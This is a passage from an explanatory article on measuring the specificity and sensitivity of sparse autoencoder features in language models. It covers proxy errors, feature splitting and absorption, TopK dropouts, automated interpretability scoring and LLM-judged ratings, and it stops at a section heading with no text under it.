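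The model itself may be uncertain whether the concept is present. If a feature's activation reflects the model's confidence, weak activations should be wrong fairly often. Bricken considers this plausible for Arabic because the model is very weak and receives many letters split in two. If so, the false positives should be tokens that are ambiguous given the text before them, such as a byte that occurs in several scripts, and the feature should not activate when earlier text rules Arabic out. The specificity plot offers a rougher test. If activation is proportional to log-odds, the log-odds of Arabic should rise in a straight line from bar to bar. The odds are 1 to 3 at a specificity of 25% and 49 to 1 at 98%, a difference of 5.0 in natural logarithms, but two points are not enough to check for a straight line.

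Many weak activations fall on related concepts. Templeton and colleagues describe a feature whose strongest activations are nearly all references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones include other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows a feature that responds most strongly to nuclear weapons and more weakly to international conflict in general. If relatedness explains these weak activations, people who cannot see the activations should rate the weaker examples as further from the concept than the strongest ones, but closer than random text. This explanation doesn't cover every weak activation. Another feature in the same paper responds most strongly to the Space Shuttle, but only some of its weaker activations relate to spacecraft.

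Activation on a seemingly related concept may also be a sign that the label is slightly wrong. Templeton and colleagues labeled one feature "transit infrastructure" because it responds strongly to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes. It also responds weakly to mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. Perhaps the feature represents ways of getting through or across something. A researcher could test that label by writing new sentences about threading a needle or passing a rope through a ring. If the new label is better, the feature should be active on these sentences, which the old label gives no reason to expect.

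Interference between features produces false positives unrelated to the label. A model that represents more concepts than it has neurons can't keep all their directions at right angles, so a strong activation of one feature can partly activate another. For example, if a second feature adds 10 units along its own direction, and that direction has a cosine of 0.2 with the first feature's encoder direction, the first feature's weighted sum rises by 2.0. With a threshold of 1.5 and no other input, the first feature's activation is 0.5, although its concept is absent. Such false positives should grow with the second feature's activation and disappear when the researcher subtracts that feature's contribution from the model's activations.

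The SAE may also have learned the feature badly. Bricken and colleagues suggest that if the SAE has fewer features than the model uses, the missing ones might show up as weak activations spread across many of the features it did learn. Training a larger SAE on the same model would test this, because the false positives should then move to features of their own. They also mention that a feature's direction may be slightly off. In that case, a simple classifier trained to detect the concept from the same activations should find a direction with fewer false positives on new text.

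The third fault is in the encoder's threshold. In the ReLU encoder, one number decides both whether a feature is active and how strongly. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) has a toy example in which the threshold that gives the best reconstruction when the concept is present leaves the feature active half the time when the concept is absent. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues separate the two decisions in *Jumping Ahead* (2024) with JumpReLU, which sets everything below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose noise produces a weighted sum of 0.4 and a real signal produces 6. ReLU keeps both. Lowering the encoder's offset by 1 removes the noise but shrinks the real activation to 5, while JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 removes the noise and leaves the real activation at 6.

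If threshold noise is the cause, the false positives should have activations just above zero and no common theme. Templeton and colleagues found that rounding the weakest activations down to zero can improve specificity without making the SAE's reconstructions much worse. That is consistent with noise but isn't strong evidence for it, because removing small activations hardly changes the reconstruction whether or not they are meaningful.

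Bricken and colleagues report that the matching feature from the second transformer is more specific than the Arabic feature at activations between 0 and 1, although the proxy is the same. Proxy errors therefore probably don't fully explain the Arabic feature's lower specificity in that range, unless the second feature is inactive on the tokens the proxy misclassifies. The rest could come from the model or from the SAE, but the comparison can't separate them because both were trained afresh.

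### Judging the disagreements by hand

Bricken and colleagues read random examples at four levels of the DNA feature's activation, including zero. At each level, they looked at tokens where the proxy detected DNA and tokens where it didn't. When the feature and the proxy disagreed, the proxy was usually wrong, as when it missed spaced triplets such as "TGG AGT". The specificity plot shows a lot of blue at low activations, marking tokens where the proxy didn't detect DNA, and this overstates how often the feature is wrong there. In one case, the proxy detected a real DNA sequence while the feature was inactive, but the feature became active on the next token.

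The characters `'-` in `5'-TCT` needed more justification because they only introduce DNA. Bricken and colleagues defend counting them as correct by showing that switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting what came next. The reasoning is sound, but it changes the label from "this is DNA" to "this is DNA or DNA is about to start". A reader with only the original label could reasonably have counted the activation as a false positive.

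This step is risky because a researcher who knows the feature was active, and hopes it is a good one, can find a reason to excuse almost any activation. Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare a new test with an imperfect older one and use a third test to settle the disagreements. They call this discrepancy analysis, and the review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* reports that experts typically advise against it because it gives biased estimates.

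The bias comes from checking only the disagreements. Suppose a researcher reads the 190 apparent false positives in the Arabic table and decides that 150 are really Arabic. Specificity rises from 81% to 96%, but nobody has read the 810 tokens on which the feature and the proxy agreed. If 40 of those were not Arabic, the true figure would be 92%. Such mistakes are unlikely for Arabic letters, but they are a real risk with a broad proxy like the one for base64, which also accepts hexadecimal strings.

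*Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a study of a respiratory virus test, reports such checks more carefully. The new test and the established one disagreed on 86 results, and a third test agreed with the new one in 55 of them. The researchers published these numbers but did not reclassify any results, because they had used the third test only on the disagreements. Bricken and colleagues took similar care and left the DNA proxy unchanged, though they concluded from their reading that the feature is "quite sensitive and specific for DNA".

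The remedy is to label the tokens blind. The researcher writes down what counts as the concept, mixes the agreements and disagreements with tokens on which the feature is inactive, and removes the activations and proxy scores. Somebody else then labels the tokens. If the active tokens in the mixture are a random sample of all active tokens, the share of them labelled as the concept estimates specificity without relying on the proxy. With 200 active tokens and a true specificity of 81%, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. Smaller samples give much less precise estimates. All ten of the random examples that Bricken and colleagues showed for the DNA feature above an activation of 6 were DNA, but ten out of ten would not be surprising even if the true share were 75%.

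Bricken and colleagues used a blinded annotator elsewhere in the study to compare features with neurons. The annotator, one of the researchers, scored 412 activation levels from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for the features' levels and 0 for the neurons', where 0 meant that the annotator couldn't guess what the neuron stood for. But for the DNA disagreements, they published a grid arranged by activation level and proxy result, so anyone who judges the examples from it knows both.

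### Does high specificity rule out polysemanticity?

Bricken and colleagues put specificity before sensitivity because they wanted to rule out polysemanticity. Their argument works well when specificity is close to 100%, but at 81% it is incomplete, because the remaining 19% of active tokens could all belong to a second concept. A feature that was active on 810 Arabic tokens and 190 cookery tokens would have the same specificity as the one in the table. The real feature's false positives are concentrated at weak activation, where the proxy, the model and the SAE are all more likely to make mistakes, and this is evidence against a second concept. A second concept that activated the feature strongly would appear as a block of blue on the right of the plot.

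The argument also depends on the concept being narrow. A feature could be 100% specific to "text that is not in English" and still respond to both Korean poetry and Russian legal documents, which have little else in common. This is why Bricken and colleagues refer to a rare and specific context. A specificity figure also holds only for the text it was measured on. If the data contain no chemical formulas, the test can't detect that a feature also responds to them.

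Another approach is to compare several concepts at once. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured how much a unit's activations differ between concepts using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they overlap less. In two language models and five datasets, SAE features separated the concepts better than the models' neurons. This measure can show that a unit responds the same way to two concepts, whereas a proxy for only one of them would count activations on the other as unexplained false positives. But it too covers only the concepts the researchers thought to include.

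## Sensitivity: is the feature active when the concept is present?

To measure specificity, a researcher starts from the tokens on which the feature is active. To measure sensitivity, the researcher starts from the tokens on which the concept is present:

$$\text{sensitivity} = P(\text{active} \mid \text{concept}) = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

FN is the number of false negatives. In the illustrative table for Arabic script, sensitivity was 62%.

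Activating examples can't include false negatives, so the researcher has to look at inactive tokens, where false negatives are rare. In the Arabic example, 490 of the 999,000 inactive tokens are Arabic, so someone reading at random would need to read about 2,000 tokens to find one. A proxy shortens the search by picking out the 1,300 Arabic tokens, and the researcher only has to check where the feature is inactive among them.

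False negatives matter most when somebody uses the feature as a detector. If a feature for harmful requests is active on a harmless one, a reviewer can read the request and dismiss it, but nobody reviews a harmful request that the feature misses. At a sensitivity of 62%, about 38% of harmful requests would go unreviewed. The misses are often systematic, so a feature that misses a word once will probably miss it again.

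Sensitivity depends on the forms the concept takes in the data. If a feature misses a particular word, its sensitivity will be lower in text where that word is frequent. The concept's base rate doesn't affect sensitivity, because the formula only counts tokens where the concept is present.

### Gaps in the Arabic, DNA and apostrophe features

The Arabic feature has a gap of this kind. In a random sample of text, Bricken and colleagues found five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", on which the feature was inactive. Another feature specific to Arabic script was active in exactly those places.

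The Arabic feature also misses part of some letters. When a letter takes two tokens, the feature is typically active only on the second, and a different feature is active on the first. In a passage where every letter takes two tokens, the feature's sensitivity would be 50% if counted by token but 100% if counted by letter. The Hebrew feature may behave similarly, since another feature is active on the byte that begins most Hebrew letters.

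By contrast, the DNA feature is the only one in its SAE devoted to DNA. It may stay inactive for the first few tokens of a sequence, probably because the model reads from left to right and a token such as "CAT" isn't enough to show that a DNA sequence has begun. Sensitivity therefore depends on sequence length. Suppose the feature always starts on the fourth token. The proxy needs two tokens, so it marks DNA from the second token on. In a sequence of 20 tokens, the feature is active on 17 of the 19 that the proxy marks, or 89%. In a sequence of five tokens, it is active on two of four, or 50%.

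Cunningham and colleagues report a similar gap in their apostrophe feature, which is active almost only on apostrophes but not on all of them. They found two more apostrophe features, one for contexts like "I'll" and one for contexts like "don't". When they removed the main feature from the model's activations, the prediction of "s" fell most, which is the usual continuation in "Dave's" or "let's". The three features therefore seem to divide apostrophes by what is likely to follow, which is useful for a model that predicts the next token.

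### Feature splitting

Gaps like these often appear when an SAE has more features. The smallest SAE that Bricken and colleagues trained, with 512 features, had one base64 feature, which seemed to be active on every token of base64 text. The SAE with 4,096 features had three base64 features, and the one with 16,384 had many more. This division of one concept among several narrower features is called feature splitting.

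The three features in the middle SAE together seem to cover what the single feature covered before. One responds more to letters and another more to digits. This split helps with prediction because two digits in a row would usually form one token, so after a single-digit token the next token is unlikely to be a digit. The third feature puzzled the researchers until they noticed that it responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text.

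Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the model uses many very similar features, and that a small SAE summarises each cluster of them with one broad feature. A larger SAE can separate the cluster. Features from a smaller SAE can both split and merge in a larger one, so the separation doesn't always form a tree.

A split feature may be a good feature whose label is too broad. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an SAE with one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Each has poor sensitivity under the label "starts with L", and a narrower label corrects this. But a larger SAE may split a general concept and have no single feature for it. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into separate features for commas,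 full stops and question marks, although the model may use the general category.

### Feature absorption

A narrower label helps less when the exceptions look arbitrary. Chanin and colleagues examined an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and found a feature that appeared to respond to tokens starting with S. It activated on most of them but not on "short", where a feature for that word activated instead. They use the term feature absorption for cases where a more specific feature activates in place of a general one. An accurate label for the general feature would have to be "starts with S, except in 'short' and some other words".

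They attribute absorption to the penalty that keeps activations sparse, and their proof can be applied to the concepts of mathematics and algebra. Text about algebra is always about mathematics, but not the other way round. Suppose the model represents mathematics by the direction $m$ and algebra by the direction $a$, where $m$ and $a$ are orthogonal unit vectors. Its activations are then $m$ on mathematical text that isn't about algebra and $m + a$ on text that is. An SAE with two features can reconstruct both activations exactly in two ways.

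Without absorption, the mathematics feature has direction $m$ and the algebra feature has direction $a$, and both are active on algebra. With absorption, the algebra feature's direction becomes $a + m$, so it can reconstruct an algebra input, $m + a$, on its own. The mathematics feature's encoder direction becomes $m - a$, so its activation on algebra is $1 - 1 = 0$.

| Solution | Text | Mathematics feature | Algebra feature | Total activation |
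|---|---|---|---|---|
| No absorption | Algebra | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| No absorption | Other mathematics | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Absorption | Algebra | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Absorption | Other mathematics | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If 4% of tokens are about algebra and 16% are about other mathematics, the average total activation is 0.04 × 2 + 0.16 × 1 = 0.24 without absorption and 0.20 with it. Both solutions reconstruct perfectly, so the penalty favours absorption. The mathematics feature is then active on only 16 of every 20 mathematical tokens, a sensitivity of 80%, while its specificity is still 100%. Many SAEs fix the length of every direction at 1, which raises the algebra feature's activation to $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41), but this is still less than the total of 2 on algebra tokens without absorption.

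Absorption can also be partial. If the algebra feature's direction is $a + \delta m$, with $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the average total becomes

$$p_{\text{algebra}}(2 - \delta) + p_{\text{other}}$$

where each $p$ is a share of all tokens. The total falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, so training can move towards absorption in small steps. The proof covers only this family of solutions, but Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one concept occurred only together with another, the SAE learned the absorbing solution.

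In a further experiment, the strength of the general concept varied. The general feature then stayed weakly active in many of the absorbed cases, with an activation of 0.22 where it would otherwise have been 1. If any activation above zero counts as a detection, such a case is a true positive, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would miss it.

### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues chose first letters for their main experiments because a program can find the first letter of any token without error. They gave the model prompts that list a few words with their first letters and end with a new word, such as "dog", whose first letter the model has to supply. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise each letter from the model's activations at that word. If the probe finds the letter but the SAE feature is inactive, the feature has missed information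 that the model has. The miss can't then be explained by the model lacking the information, which is the likely explanation for the DNA feature's late start.

For each of the 26 letters, "A is for Absorption" picked the SAE feature whose encoder direction was most similar to that of a linear probe for words starting with that letter. It used SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Gemma 2. No SAE's features matched the probe's F1, and the "starts with S" feature had an F1 of 0.81. Letter features tended to have high specificity and low sensitivity in SAEs with few active features per token, and tended to have low specificity and high sensitivity in SAEs with many.

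To find out what replaced that feature on "short", the researchers set one feature at a time to zero and measured the change in the model's score for the correct letter relative to its average score for the others. Setting the "short" feature to zero lowered this measure by more than 6, while no other feature had an effect above 0.5. The "short" feature's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's as the main feature's was, but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's "starts with S" direction. When they first removed the probe's direction from the "short" feature, setting the feature to zero no longer had a significant effect. This is strong evidence that the "short" feature carried the information about the letter.

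Their absorption rate extends this test to many words:

1. They identify the main feature for a letter, or several if the letter has split.
2. They collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main features are inactive.
3. They estimate how much each remaining feature affects the model's answer.
4. They count an absorption if the most important feature is at least slightly similar to the probe (a cosine above 0.025) and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.
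5. They divide the count by the number of tokens with that letter that the probe classifies correctly.

Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in SAEs with more features and in those with fewer features active at once. The measured rates are probably underestimates, because the test excludes cases where several features share the absorption or where the main feature is still weakly active. The test also stops at layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because after that the model has already copied the letter to the end of the prompt. However, first letters may be unusually prone to absorption, because thousands of words start with each letter and many of those words have their own features, so rates may differ for other concepts.

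Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller SAEs inside larger ones, are a possible remedy. Each one has to reconstruct the activations by itself, which encourages the smallest to keep general features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) compared five kinds of SAE on artificial data with known concepts. The Matryoshka features detected those concepts best, although the SAE reconstructed the data poorly.

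### The fixed budget in TopK SAEs

A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ highest-scoring features and sets the rest to zero, with no penalty on the size of activations. Absorption also occurs in these SAEs, because merging two features frees one of the $k$ places for another feature. The limit also creates a new kind of false negative, in which a feature is set to zero because other features' scores have risen above its own.

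In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied these dropouts in GPT-2 small. They had a language model paraphrase texts on which a feature was active, then measured how often the feature stayed active. For rare features (active in 0.5% to 5% of cases), this rate fell from 65.0% in an SAE with 3,072 features and $k$ = 32 to 58.5% in one with 12,288 features and $k$ = 128. For features active in at least half of cases, it fell only from 99.8% to 95.6%.

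To separate the effects of the two changes, Huang and colleagues trained SAEs with every combination of three sizes and three values of $k$. The number of features made little difference, because the averages for the three sizes were within 1.9 percentage points of each other. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered the average for rare features by 14.8 points, from 64.5% to 49.7%, even though it improved reconstruction.

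Features drop out more often when more places are available because the extra places go to features with lower scores. Many of these scores are almost equal, so a small change in wording can reorder them. When the researchers grouped active features by how far their scores were above the cutoff, 94.1% of those in the closest group dropped out after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% in the farthest group. One feature held the last of 128 places for a sentence about a band whose music "transcends language". It fell to 155th when the sentence was reworded to describe the band as surpassing language barriers.

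This result is compatible with the finding that letter features are more sensitive when more features are active, because the two studies use different denominators. Chanin and colleagues count all tokens with the letter, whereas Huang and colleagues count only texts on which the feature was already active. Suppose a concept occurs in 100 texts. With a small $k$, a feature is active on 40 of them and stays active on 26 of the 40 paraphrases, or 65%. With a large $k$, a feature is active on 80 and stays active on 40 of the 80 paraphrases, or 50%. The second feature is less stable, but it detects the concept in twice as many of the original texts. Some features are also right to become inactive, since a feature for a particular word should not be active on a paraphrase that removes the word.

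To fix this, Huang and colleagues add a term to the training loss. If a feature is active on the original text, the term penalises the SAE unless the feature's score on the paraphrase is clearly above the scores just below the cutoff. On 1,712 pairs of texts not used to choose the method, this raised the share for rare features from 46.7% to 55.5% and barely changed reconstruction. A simpler method, which widened the gap at the cutoff for all features, quadrupled the reconstruction error and made rare features less stable.

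The repair helped in GPT-2, but nearly half of the rare activations still disappeared. The absolute figures also depend heavily on the texts. The same unrepaired SAEs scored 58.5% on the 148 pairs that the researchers used to choose the method. The repair had little effect in other models, raising the score by 1.7 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B and lowering it by 0.8 points in Gemma 2 9B.

### One feature or the group

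When several features share a concept, a researcher can test one of them or count the concept as detected if any feature in the group is active. This choice can change the measured sensitivity. In an example from *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), the main feature for words starting with S misses three words out of ten, but other features cover all three, so sensitivity is 70% for the main feature alone and 100% for the group.

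A group also has the false positives of all its members. In the mathematics example, a sample of 1,000 tokens contains 40 about algebra and 160 about other mathematics. Suppose each of the two features is also active on 10 tokens unrelated to mathematics, and that none of these tokens are shared.

| What is tested | Label | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics feature | Mathematics | 80% | 94% |
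| Algebra feature | Mathematics | 20% | 80% |
| Algebra feature | Algebra | 100% | 80% |
| Either feature active | Mathematics | 100% | 91% |

The researcher has to choose the group before measuring its sensitivity. Almost every token has some active feature, so a researcher who keeps adding features that are active on the misses can reach 100% without learning anything. Chanin and colleagues use a stricter rule, *k*-sparse probing. They train a classifier on the best single feature, then on the best two, and so on. They add a feature to the group only if it raises F1 by more than 0.03. For the letter L, the second feature raised F1 by about 0.08 because it covered the capital letters. For N, no added feature raised F1 by as much as 0.01.

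This rule works for splitting because a few features cover most of the concept. Absorbing features usually cover one word each, so none of them raises F1 enough to join the group. Including them all could take hundreds of features, and a linear probe would then be a simpler detector.

Another approach is to measure how much of the concept each feature contributes to the SAE's reconstruction. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, does this with an absorption score:

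$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}$$

Here $a_i$ is a feature's activation, $d_i$ is its direction and $p$ is the probe's direction. If the main features are inactive and others supply the concept, the score is 1. In the artificial example where the general feature's activation fell from 1 to 0.22, the other feature supplied the remaining 0.78, so the score would be about 0.78. A simple count of active and inactive cases would show no problem in that example, because the general feature is still active at 0.22.

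The right test depends on the claim. If a researcher labels one feature or uses it as an alarm, that feature's own sensitivity matters, and a miss counts even if other features in the SAE are active. If the claim is that the model represents a concept, it is better to test a group of features together. Turner, Jermyn and Batson (Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, July 2024) found some evidence that several features together represent a broad topic, but were unsure whether this explained all the gaps they saw.

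Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, also argue for testing families of related features, such as "fruit" with "apple", "banana" and "pear". They use "absorption" for nearly the opposite case, in which one general direction replaces the specific features. If $k$ specific concepts occur together, representing each separately costs $\lambda k$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty per active feature. A single general feature costs only $\lambda$ but leaves a reconstruction error of $\alpha^2 k$, where $\alpha$ is the size of what distinguishes each specific concept from the general one. The general feature is cheaper when

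$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

With two concepts and $\alpha$ = 0.5, this happens when the penalty is above 0.5. In Pythia-160m, a small open model, Zhang and colleagues added a family's general direction to the activations, which shifted the model's output toward the general category. Adding a specific direction from the same family had the same median effect. A general feature can therefore be inactive while the model still uses the general concept.

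## Concepts that no simple rule can detect

A program can recognise Arabic letters, but it can't easily recognise text about "brain sciences", the label of a feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. A search for "brain" wrongly matches "brainstorm" and "brain drain", and it misses a neuroscience passage about how scar tissue stops axons from growing. A longer word list would fix some misses but add new errors, because a word like "cortex" can also refer to the outer layer of a kidney or a plant stem.

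"Deception" is even harder to detect, because the words may not show it. "I posted the cheque yesterday" is a lie if the cheque is still in a drawer. The label could also cover texts that discuss deception, stories in which somebody lies, or cases where the model itself misleads a user. As with "Arabic script", the researcher has to choose between these meanings before looking at where the feature is active.

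The usual replacement for a hand-written proxy is a language model that judges whether the concept is present in a text. The model can serve as a proxy if its input contains only the text and a description of the concept. If the input also shows where the feature was active, the model's answers are no longer independent of the feature.

### Automated interpretability and the errors it misses

Automated interpretability uses a language model to write and score labels for features. In 2023, OpenAI researchers applied it to about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote a label for each neuron from examples of its activity. Using the label but not the activations, it then predicted how active the neuron would be on each token of ten passages. Five of the passages contained the neuron's strongest activations, and the other five were a random sample. The label's score is the correlation between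 the predicted and real activations, with 1 for a perfect match.

A wrong label can get a perfect score in this test, as Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, showed with a simple example. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The predictions for the five top passages are correct because the neuron is active on "2000" in all of them. The mistake shows only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If a share $q$ of all passages contains it, the probability of catching the mistake is

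$$1 - (1 - q)^5$$

With $q$ at 0.1%, this is about 0.5%. The label would almost always pass, although the neuron misses one of its two years.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues then tested 300 real labels with scores of at least 0.8, which only 0.6% of the neurons reached. To measure sensitivity, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put them into sentences. To measure specificity, they searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether these fit the label. Average sensitivity was 64% and average specificity was 50%. (The paper calls these precision and recall respectively, the same swap as in Oikarinen and colleagues' work.) One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday. Among these 300 labels, higher GPT-4 scores did not go with better results, though all the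 scores were already high.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) describes the same fault. A feature was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet a label that covered every use of "stop" scored well. Measured against that label, the feature has perfect specificity but poor sensitivity, as with the label "animal" in the pet example. The score favours such broad labels, and the problem gets worse as larger SAEs learn more specific features. Catching the error would require running GPT-4 on enough text to include many other uses of "stop", which was extremely expensive.

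One response is to change the formula. In *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), a judge reads four passages on which the feature is active and four on which it is inactive. The score for each feature is

$$I = \frac{2\, r^{+} r^{-}}{r^{+} + r^{-}}$$

Here $r^{+}$ is the share of active passages that fit the label and $r^{-}$ is the share of inactive passages that don't. A label such as "English text" might fit all eight passages, but it would then score zero because $r^{-}$ would be 0. The label "stop" could still score 1, since four ordinary inactive passages may well not contain the word. The choice of inactive passages matters more than the formula. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a harder test that adds inactive passages on which a feature with a similar direction is active. For the "don't stop" feature, these might include other phrases with "stop".

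Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, report four separate measures instead of one score:

- **Clarity:** a language model writes texts from the label, and these should activate the feature more strongly than ordinary text does.
- **Responsiveness:** ordinary texts that contain the concept should activate the feature more strongly than those that don't.
- **Purity:** the feature's strong activations should occur only on texts that contain the concept.
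- **Faithfulness:** changing the feature's activation should make the model write about the concept more often.

One of their features responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label is just "belt". A single score would hide the difference between the feature's purity, which is high because the strongly activating texts do contain the word "belt", and its clarity, which is low because newly written sentences about belts rarely use the expression.

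The separate measures also showed that a high prediction score can hide poor specificity. Puri and colleagues looked at published labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 and selected the top 10% by prediction score. These labels were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse than average on purity. The model that wrote them had been trained on labels with high prediction scores, so it may have learned to raise the score without describing the neurons better.

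### Rating activations from 0 to 3

Templeton and colleagues measured specificity on its own. They chose four features, for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. For each one, Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations by comparing the label with the text around the active token:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The concept has nothing to do with the passage |
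| 1 | The concept is only vaguely related to the passage, or related to a part far from the highlighted text |
| 2 | The concept is loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the text near it |
| 3 | The concept clearly describes the highlighted text |

The ratings were high for strong activations and fell as activations weakened. Templeton and colleagues were not very worried about the low ratings, because they expect the strongest activations to affect the model most. Critics have disputed this for the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

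A rating is more informative than a yes or no, but turning it into a specificity figure requires a threshold. Suppose 100 weak activations receive 40 threes, 30 twos, 20 ones and 10 zeros. Specificity is 40% if only a three counts as the concept and 70% if a two also counts. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the threshold could decide whether a passage about another San Francisco landmark counts as a false positive.

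Claude's ratings were not blind, because it saw only texts on which the feature was active, with the activating part highlighted. A judge that tends to find connections would give generous ratings, and there were no inactive texts to check for this bias.

Templeton and colleagues checked some ratings by hand. They also applied the rubric to randomly chosen features and neurons, and Claude rated the features significantly more specific. This shows that Claude didn't rate everything equally highly, but not how accurate any one rating is. The four main features also don't show how specific the average feature is, because the researchers picked concepts that would be easy to judge.

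### Searching ordinary text for the concept

Templeton and colleagues gave two reasons for not also measuring sensitivity. First, they had no unbiased way to generate text about a concept. A model that writes passages about brain science may keep covering the same few topics, so the passages would not represent the ways the concept comes up in practice. Second, a feature might represent something narrower than its label, and would then be inactive on much of the text that fits the label.

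Scaling Monosemanticity reports one basic check, on the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The check used the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, with any English in brackets removed. The feature was strongly active on every sentence and had a higher average activation than any other feature. This is good evidence that the feature doesn't depend on English spelling. But every sentence names the bridge and describes it in an encyclopedia's style, so the check can't show how often the feature misses a passing reference.

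Two months later, Turner, Jermyn and Batson avoided biased writing by having Claude search existing text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens for each of the four concepts and rated the concept's relevance from 0 to 10. It saw the concept and the text but not the feature's activations, so its ratings could serve as a proxy. The researchers counted the concept as detected if the feature was active anywhere in the snippet, which is more lenient than counting by token.

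The Golden Gate Bridge appeared too rarely to give enough snippets. The other three features were inactive on most snippets that contained their concepts, even when Claude rated the concept as highly relevant and people who spot-checked the snippets agreed. The brain sciences feature missed the passage about axons and scar tissue, which Claude rated 10, and the tourist attractions feature missed a description of Angkor Wat, rated 9. Another feature, which responds to the history of tourist attractions, was active on every snippet rated 9 or 10 for that concept. For brain sciences, the most sensitive feature in the SAE seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on people, many of them unrelated to brains.

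A search like this needs a very accurate judge when the concept is rare. Suppose 160 of the 160,000 snippets contain the concept, and the judge finds 144 of them. If it also wrongly accepts 0.1% of the other snippets, it adds about 160 false ones. A perfect feature would then be active on 144 of 304 snippets and appear to have a sensitivity of 47%. Turner, Jermyn and Batson reduced this risk by keeping only snippets with very high ratings and reading some of them. The misses they show are real examples of the concept, so they aren't due to judge errors.

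### Writing new texts without a label

A miss in these tests may only mean that the label is too broad. Tian and colleagues removed this uncertainty by testing features without labels:

1. They collect 15 short texts that activate the feature, ten from its strongest activations and five from a sample that favours stronger ones.
2. GPT-4.1-mini reads these texts and writes ten new ones like them.
3. They run the new texts through the model and calculate the share that activates the feature.

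If a feature is active on seven of the ten new texts, its sensitivity is 0.7. In early trials, adding a label to the instructions made the texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

The main test used an SAE with about one million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 in an automated interpretability test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. Each sensitivity estimate is rough because it uses only ten texts. If the texts were independent, a feature with a true sensitivity of 0.7 would score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time, so some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 23.

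Human annotators checked whether the low scores were due to GPT-4.1-mini writing poor imitations. They compared texts with a feature's activating examples without knowing where the texts came from. They judged 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature to be indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the 24 real activating texts. Only one of the failed texts seemed unrelated. The check was small and covered only features with high interpretability scores, but it makes bad writing an unlikely cause of most of the misses.

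Average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew, from between 0.92 and 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. Seven kinds of SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs, showed the same trend. Labels also seem to get worse as SAEs grow. In a comparison by Puri and colleagues, average clarity fell from 0.57 in SAEs with about 16,000 features to 0.46 in those with about 65,000, perhaps because narrower concepts are harder to put into words.

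These averages leave out many features. Tian and colleagues excluded any feature that had fewer than 15 activating texts in two million tokens or that often became inactive when they shortened the texts to about 20 tokens. Together these rules removed 51% of features in the 65,000-feature SAEs and 79% in the million-feature ones. The remaining features are common and need little context, so the results provide almost no evidence about a rare feature that depends on a long conversation, as a deception feature might. Because the excluded share grows with SAE size, the true fall in sensitivity could be larger or smaller than the measured one.

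The method can't show that a label is too broad. Suppose a feature labelled "harmful requests" responds only to requests about explosives. Its examples and the new texts would all be about explosives, so the feature could score 1.0 while missing every request about poisons. The search of ordinary text would expose that gap because it starts from the label, and a researcher who wants to rely on a label needs a test that does this. This difference between the methods may partly explain why Tian and colleagues found high average sensitivity while three features in Claude 3 Sonnet missed most of their labelled concepts, though the models and SAEs also differ.

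### The same meaning in another script, language or dataset

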